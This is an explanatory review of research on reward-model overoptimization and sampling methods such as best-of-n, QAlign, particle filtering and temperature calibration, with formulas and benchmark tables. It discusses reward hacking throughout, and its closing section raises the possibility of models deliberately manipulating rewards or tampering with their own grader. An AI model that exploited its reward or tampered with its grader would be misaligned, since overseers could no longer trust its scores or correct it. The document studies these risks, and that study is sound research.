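In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true utility changes as optimization against a flawed reward gets stronger. Human judgments were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimized a language model's answers against each proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the large reward model.

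The large model's score, which plays the part of true utility, rose and then fell under both methods. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the curves:

best-of-n: true score = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d (a − b ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Under this formula, the true score falls back to its starting level at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks. If it peaks at 32 draws (2.5 nats), it loses the whole gain by about 60,000 draws (10 nats).

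Larger proxies and proxies trained on more data led to higher true scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true score mainly to extremal Goodhart, because the true score would keep rising if the proxy's only errors were independent and normally distributed.

Most of Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. Adding one raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence, as the theory of the Gibbs distribution predicts, but did not measurably improve the true score. The penalty only made the model stop diverging from its starting point sooner. Training towards a Gibbs distribution therefore gave no better true score than ordinary training stopped at the same divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

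### A random walk over written answers

The sampler of Faria and Smith, called QAlign, is a Metropolis walk over texts with a fixed Gibbs distribution as its target. It starts from one of the base model's answers. At each step, the program cuts the current answer y at a random token, has the base model write a new ending, and moves to the result y′ with probability

min(1, exp(β (r(y′) − r(y))) · |y| / |y′|)

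where |y| is the length of y in tokens. The general Metropolis rule also contains the base probabilities of both answers and the chances of proposing each from the other. The base model writes the new endings, so the base probabilities appear in both places and cancel. The lengths remain because the cut falls on any one token with probability 1/|y| in one direction and 1/|y′| in the other. At β = 1, for example, a proposal that lowers the reward by 1 and lengthens the answer from 200 to 250 tokens has a 29% chance of acceptance.

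The program therefore never needs the base model's probabilities, so it can run on a closed model that only returns text. Each step generates half an answer on average, so a walk uses about half as many tokens as generating one new answer per step. But the steps have to run one after another, so the walk is slow even on fast hardware.

Faria and Smith chose β so that the walk accepted about half of its proposals on 128 training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. They used β = 1 for a reward model trained on math and β = 2 for a general one.

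An acceptance rate of 50% means fairly mild optimization pressure. If rewards follow a bell curve and every proposal is a completely new answer, it corresponds to a βσ of 0.95. QAlign keeps part of the old answer, so the reward changes less at each step and the same acceptance rate corresponds to a larger βσ, about 1.35 if old and new rewards have a correlation of 0.5. Best-of-n with 1,024 draws has an effective βσ of about 3.1 by Faria and Smith's conversion. Best-of-4 would raise the average reward about as much as a sampler with βσ = 1. At large budgets, the experiments therefore compare mild sampling with much stronger optimization, and some of the difference must come from the amount of pressure rather than the method of choosing answers.

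In the first experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated up to 4,096 solutions to each GSM8K question. The reward model was trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions. QAlign's error rate kept falling as computation increased. The error rate of best-of-n fell faster at first and was below QAlign's for a while, but then it began to rise. A majority vote over the base model's answers, which doesn't use the reward model, improved early and then leveled off.

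The researchers repeated the test on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in GSM8K questions and adds irrelevant clauses. The reward model had been trained on the original questions and was less reliable here. Best-of-n's results worsened more than the majority vote's. With enough computation, QAlign matched the majority vote, so using the less reliable reward was no worse than ignoring it, but had no clear advantage.

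### How much of the gain comes from voting

A second experiment used a general reward model and the open model Tülu 3 8B on five benchmarks. They cover competition mathematics (MATH500), grade-school mathematics, misleading questions (TruthfulQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Redux) and following instructions (IFEval). With 1,024 samples per question, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Method | MATH500 | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MMLU-Redux | IFEval | Average |
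|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 31.6 | 74.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 59.3 | 53.5 |
| Weighted vote | 53.0 | 85.2 | 46.1 | 62.2 | 49.5 | 59.2 |
| Majority vote | 49.4 | 86.3 | 43.7 | 59.4 | 72.6 | 62.3 |
| QAlign | 58.0 | 87.8 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 75.4 | 67.1 |

Faria and Smith report that QAlign improved on a single answer by 57%, which implies that single answers averaged about 43. Even best-of-1,024 was therefore better on average than no optimization.

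QAlign returns the most common final answer among all the positions of the walk, not a single draw from the Gibbs distribution. For open-ended tasks, it returns the text that shares the most words with the others. The majority vote takes the most common answer among plain samples from the base model, without using the reward, and it beats best-of-n by 8.8 points, about two thirds of QAlign's 13.6-point lead.

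Voting can protect against an overrated answer or make the problem worse. Suppose the Gibbs distribution gives the correct answer a probability of 40%, gives one overrated wrong answer 30%, and spreads the rest over many other wrong answers. A single draw is right 40% of the time, while a vote over many draws is almost always right. Now suppose that lowering the temperature raises the overrated answer to 40% and reduces the correct one to 30%. A single draw is still right 30% of the time, but the vote is almost always wrong. Voting maximizes over final answers, using frequency as the score, so it avoids exploits only when none of them is the most common answer.

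The weighted vote draws answers from the base model and counts each one with weight exp(βr). Given enough samples, it returns the same answer as a vote over draws from the Gibbs distribution at that β, so it is a useful check on the distribution's role. Its average is below that of the majority vote.

The whole shortfall comes from IFEval. On the other four benchmarks, the majority vote averages 59.7, the weighted vote 61.6 and QAlign 65.0. Weighting by reward seems to help when questions have definite answers, though less than voting does. On IFEval, two methods with the same kind of target scored 49.5 and 75.4, so at least one was probably still far from that target after 1,024 samples. Faria and Smith's explanation is that the weighted vote cannot steer towards good answers that the base model rarely writes. If that is right, QAlign's lead over the weighted vote comes from a more efficient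 search and is not evidence that the Gibbs distribution itself resists exploits.

The most direct test would compare a single answer from the end of the walk with best-of-n at the same average proxy reward. Faria and Smith do not report this comparison. Soft best-of-n and the chi-squared method of Huang, Block and colleagues both return single draws, but the chi-squared method does not target a Gibbs distribution.

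### Sampling partial solutions

QAlign scores only finished answers. Some reward models, called process reward models, also score unfinished ones, which lets a program drop bad solutions early. Beam search does this by keeping the highest-scoring partial solutions after each step. In *A Probabilistic Inference Approach to Inference-Time Scaling of LLMs*, Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025) replace that choice with a random one. Their method, particle filtering, works on N partial solutions, called particles:

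1. Let the language model add one step to every particle.
2. Score each particle with the process reward model.
3. Draw N particles from this set, with repetition, giving each a probability proportional to the exponential of its score.
4. Go back to the first step until all the solutions are finished.

If four particles have scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the highest-scoring one has an 81% chance of being picked on each draw, and the others have 11%, 4% and 4%. Beam search with a beam width of one would keep the highest-scoring particle and discard the rest.

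Puri and colleagues defend sampling by arguing that errors in the reward move a distribution's mode more easily than its typical set. The mode is the single most probable outcome, and the typical set is the much larger group of outcomes that together hold nearly all the probability.

When a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is tossed 100 times, the most likely sequence is all heads, but nearly every sequence that comes up has between 45 and 75 heads. If an error adds 20 to the score of one particular sequence with 60 heads, at β = 1, that sequence becomes the mode, because it was only 16.2 nats less likely than all heads. A perfect search would then return it every time, while a sampler would draw it with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻²¹. That probability stays small until the error approaches about 67, where it reaches one half.

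The argument fails for small errors that affect many outcomes. Suppose the reward instead overrates every head by 0.5. The mode is still all heads, but typical sequences now have about 71 heads instead of 60. A reward model that slightly favors a certain style at every step of a solution makes this kind of error.

The algorithm may also amplify such errors. In theory, the target weights each solution by its base probability times the product of its step scores, which is a Gibbs distribution at β = 1 with the sum of the log scores as the reward. The published procedure, however, rescores the whole partial solution in every round and resamples on that score. If the reward model overrates an opening by 0.1, each round counts that error again, and after 50 rounds it has multiplied the opening's odds by e⁵, or about 150.

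With a budget of 64 solutions per problem, the percentages of MATH500 problems solved were:

| Model | Single answer | Best-of-n | Parallel beam search | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8 | 46.6 | 52.8 | 59.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9 | 58.6 | 65.7 | 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0 | 82.6 | 83.4 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6 | 83.0 | 85.4 | 87.0 |

Best-of-n scores only finished solutions, so its lower accuracy may have nothing to do with picking the highest score. The parallel beam search is a better comparison because, like particle filtering, it uses scores of partial solutions. Particle filtering was more accurate than this beam search with every model, by 1.6 to 8.7 percentage points. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, it solved one or two more. Puri and colleagues estimate that particle filtering needs between a sixteenth and a quarter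 of the computation that search-based methods need to reach the same accuracy.

They also varied the reward model, on 100 of the problems. One weaker model, EurusPRM-Stage2, gave poor results with few particles but caught up with the best reward model as the number of particles grew. This is mildly encouraging, because more computation might have been expected to do harm with a weak reward model. They did not report how beam search performs with the same reward model.

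### When the particles collapse

*Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, by Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), comes partly from the same research group and is less favorable to plain particle filtering. The researchers took the first 1,000 tokens of solutions to 128 MATH500 problems and completed each partial solution many times to estimate how often it led to a correct answer. The process reward model's scores were consistently too high.

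Overconfident early scores make a few particles take over before there is much evidence about which is best. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size:

ESS = 1 / Σ wᵢ²

Here wᵢ is the chance of drawing particle i. In the example with scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0, the ESS is 1.5 out of 4. After several such rounds, all the particles descend from the same opening, and the method behaves much like a greedy search. If the opening is wrong, more steps cannot correct it, because the procedure never revises earlier steps.

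Their remedy, entropic annealing, raises the temperature of the resampling when the particles become too alike. At step t out of T, the temperature is

1/β = (N / ESS) · (1 − t/T)

They apply the rule only in the first half of a solution and only when the ESS is below half of N, so the temperature never drops below 1. A quarter of the way through, the rule sets the example's temperature to 2.0, which lowers the leading particle's chance from 81% to 55%.

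The table shows the percentages solved by a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on four sets of mathematics problems.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH500 | DeepMath | OmniMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 92.97 | 57.81 | 20.31 | 10.15 |
| Beam search | 91.40 | 62.50 | 21.09 | 9.37 |
| Particle filtering | 93.75 | 60.15 | 22.65 | 8.59 |
| With entropic annealing | 93.75 | 66.42 | 25.00 | 10.15 |

On MATH500, beam search did better than particle filtering, contrary to the typical-set argument. But each column covers only 128 problems, so beam search solved just three more than particle filtering, and the annealed version solved five more than beam search. Across all eight comparisons, including those with a 7-billion-parameter model, particle filtering was ahead of beam search in four, behind in three and level in one. These results support random selection much less strongly than those of Puri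 and colleagues, although they used a different version of beam search.

Longer solutions involve more rounds of resampling, which create more chances to collapse. With solutions of up to 12,000 tokens on the 2025 AIME problems, Qwen3-1.7B scored 26.6% with particle filtering, 28.8% with best-of-n and 38.9% with entropic annealing. Plain particle filtering also tended to produce shorter solutions than the annealed version did.

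The annealed particles had lower scores than the plain ones early on but higher scores later. This suggests that annealing succeeded because raising the temperature at the start helped the search find answers that the reward model scored higher, rather than because a higher temperature protects against reward errors. On these problems, the reward model was good enough that finding higher-scoring answers led to more correct ones. In all these tests, the program also picked the finished solution with the highest score. Giannone and colleagues say that their method can correct for overconfidence but not for a reward that is consistently wrong.

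Later work examines the same weakness. In the experiments in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026), particle methods raised the reward only by making the final set of texts less varied, as measured by the number of distinct four-word sequences. The paper also notes that someone who asks a question can use only one of the particles, so the others count as extra computation. *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (2026) gives conditions on the process reward model under which particle filtering provably works, and describes a failure that an added rejection step avoids. Before that paper, the only method with a proof of robustness to errors in process rewards was a walk that sometimes deletes its latest token, which plain particle filtering cannot do.

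### Choosing how far to trust the reward

None of these experiments adjusted the temperature to the quality of the reward. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, by Wang and colleagues, did so using a small set of questions with known answers. The method weights the base model by α and the reward by β, as in the earlier formula, and picks the weights that make sampled answers most accurate. If α is fixed at 1 and β cannot be negative, the method is essentially HedgeTune.

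In the first test, LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images, answered multiple-choice science questions. Each question had at most five options, so Wang and colleagues could compute the Gibbs distribution exactly, and neither slow mixing nor incomplete training could affect the result. They built artificial rewards that favored the correct answer a chosen percentage of the time, set the weights using 200 questions, and tested on 4,041 others. Without any reward, sampling from the model was right 63.4% of the time, and always taking its most probable answer was right 66.1% of the time.

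Once the reward's accuracy fell to about 40%, the best β was zero, so the sampler did best by ignoring the reward. When the researchers allowed negative values, the best β below that point was negative. Bayes' rule shows why. If the reward favors the correct one of k options with probability p, and otherwise favors a wrong one at random, the evidence is worth

ln( p (k − 1) / (1 − p) )

This is zero at p = 1/k, the accuracy of random guessing, which averages roughly 40% on these questions. A reward that is right less often than random guessing is evidence against the answer it favors. At any positive β, a Gibbs sampler wrongly shifts probability toward that answer, though less than a maximizer does.

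The second test compared sampling with maximizing more directly. One of four small language models wrote up to 200 solutions to each GSM8K problem, and each solution's score was a weighted sum of how probable it was under each of the four models. The researchers calibrated the weights on 200 problems, then either sampled a solution from the resulting distribution or picked the one with the highest score. Sampling with calibrated weights usually did better than best-of-n with uncalibrated scores, and it improved more steadily as the number of solutions grew. Picking the solution with the highest calibrated score did better still. But when the strongest model, Phi-3.5-mini, wrote the solutions, all the methods were within a few percentage points of each other.

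Wang and colleagues explain this result with yes-or-no questions. Let Z be the logarithm of the odds that the sampler gives the right answer, and suppose it follows a bell curve across questions. Picking the higher score is right whenever Z is above zero. The sampler is right with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Z)), so it wastes some of the evidence on every question where the score points the right way. Their approximate formula gives:

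| Mean of Z | Standard deviation of Z | Sampling is right | Picking the highest is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 70% | 84% |
| 2 | 2 | 78% | 84% |
| 10 | 10 | 84% | 84% |
| −1 | 1 | 30% | 16% |

The second row doubles all the weights in the first. This doesn't affect the maximizer but makes the sampler more accurate, so calibrating the weights for accuracy increases them until the sampler is nearly a maximizer. In the last row, the score is misleading on most questions, and the sampler does better than the maximizer. Sampling moves accuracy towards 50%, which lowers accuracy when the score is good and limits the damage when it is bad. Designers who have checked the score against known answers can usually tell which case they are in, at least for ordinary questions.

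Improving the score can also help more than changing how the program chooses. In Wang and colleagues' model, a pool of 16 graders that are each right 69% of the time would be right 98% of the time if their errors were independent, but only 75% of the time if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Reward models trained on similar data may well be open to the same exploits, in which case a larger pool would add little.

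*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) keeps best-of-n but subtracts a penalty from the scores of answers about which the system is uncertain. The paper learns the penalty from grade-school mathematics only and tests it on competition mathematics and general reasoning tasks. Such a penalty can move the highest score away from an exploit, which lowering β cannot do. But it works only if the system is uncertain about the exploit, so an exploit that resembles ordinary good work would keep its high score.

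### Exploits too rare for these benchmarks

The sampling experiments used models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write the answers, and most of the problems were mathematical. Math problems are easy to grade, but they also favor voting, because correct solutions agree on the final answer while mistakes often differ. Many tasks for agents don't have a final answer that can be counted this way.

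The errors in these tests were mostly wrong solutions that the reward model scored highly, and the base model wrote them fairly often. The exploits that make a Gibbs sampler dangerous in the earlier calculations are much rarer and have much higher scores. Suppose one answer in a million is such an exploit. A run of best-of-1,024 on all 500 problems of MATH500 draws 512,000 answers, so it has only a 40% chance of including the exploit. If the exploit appeared, best-of-n would get one problem wrong because of it, and the resulting drop of 0.2 percentage points would be too small to notice. A short random walk could also miss the exploit, even if it had half the probability in the target distribution.

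In these experiments, a wrong answer also affects only its own score. Gao and colleagues warned that their models were not capable enough to manipulate the reward deliberately, and that their curves might not hold for models that are. The systems that answered questions in the later tests could not edit the reward model, change the tests or act in any environment where changes would last until the next question. These experiments therefore do not measure whether a sampling agent is slower than a maximizing one to tamper with its own grader.
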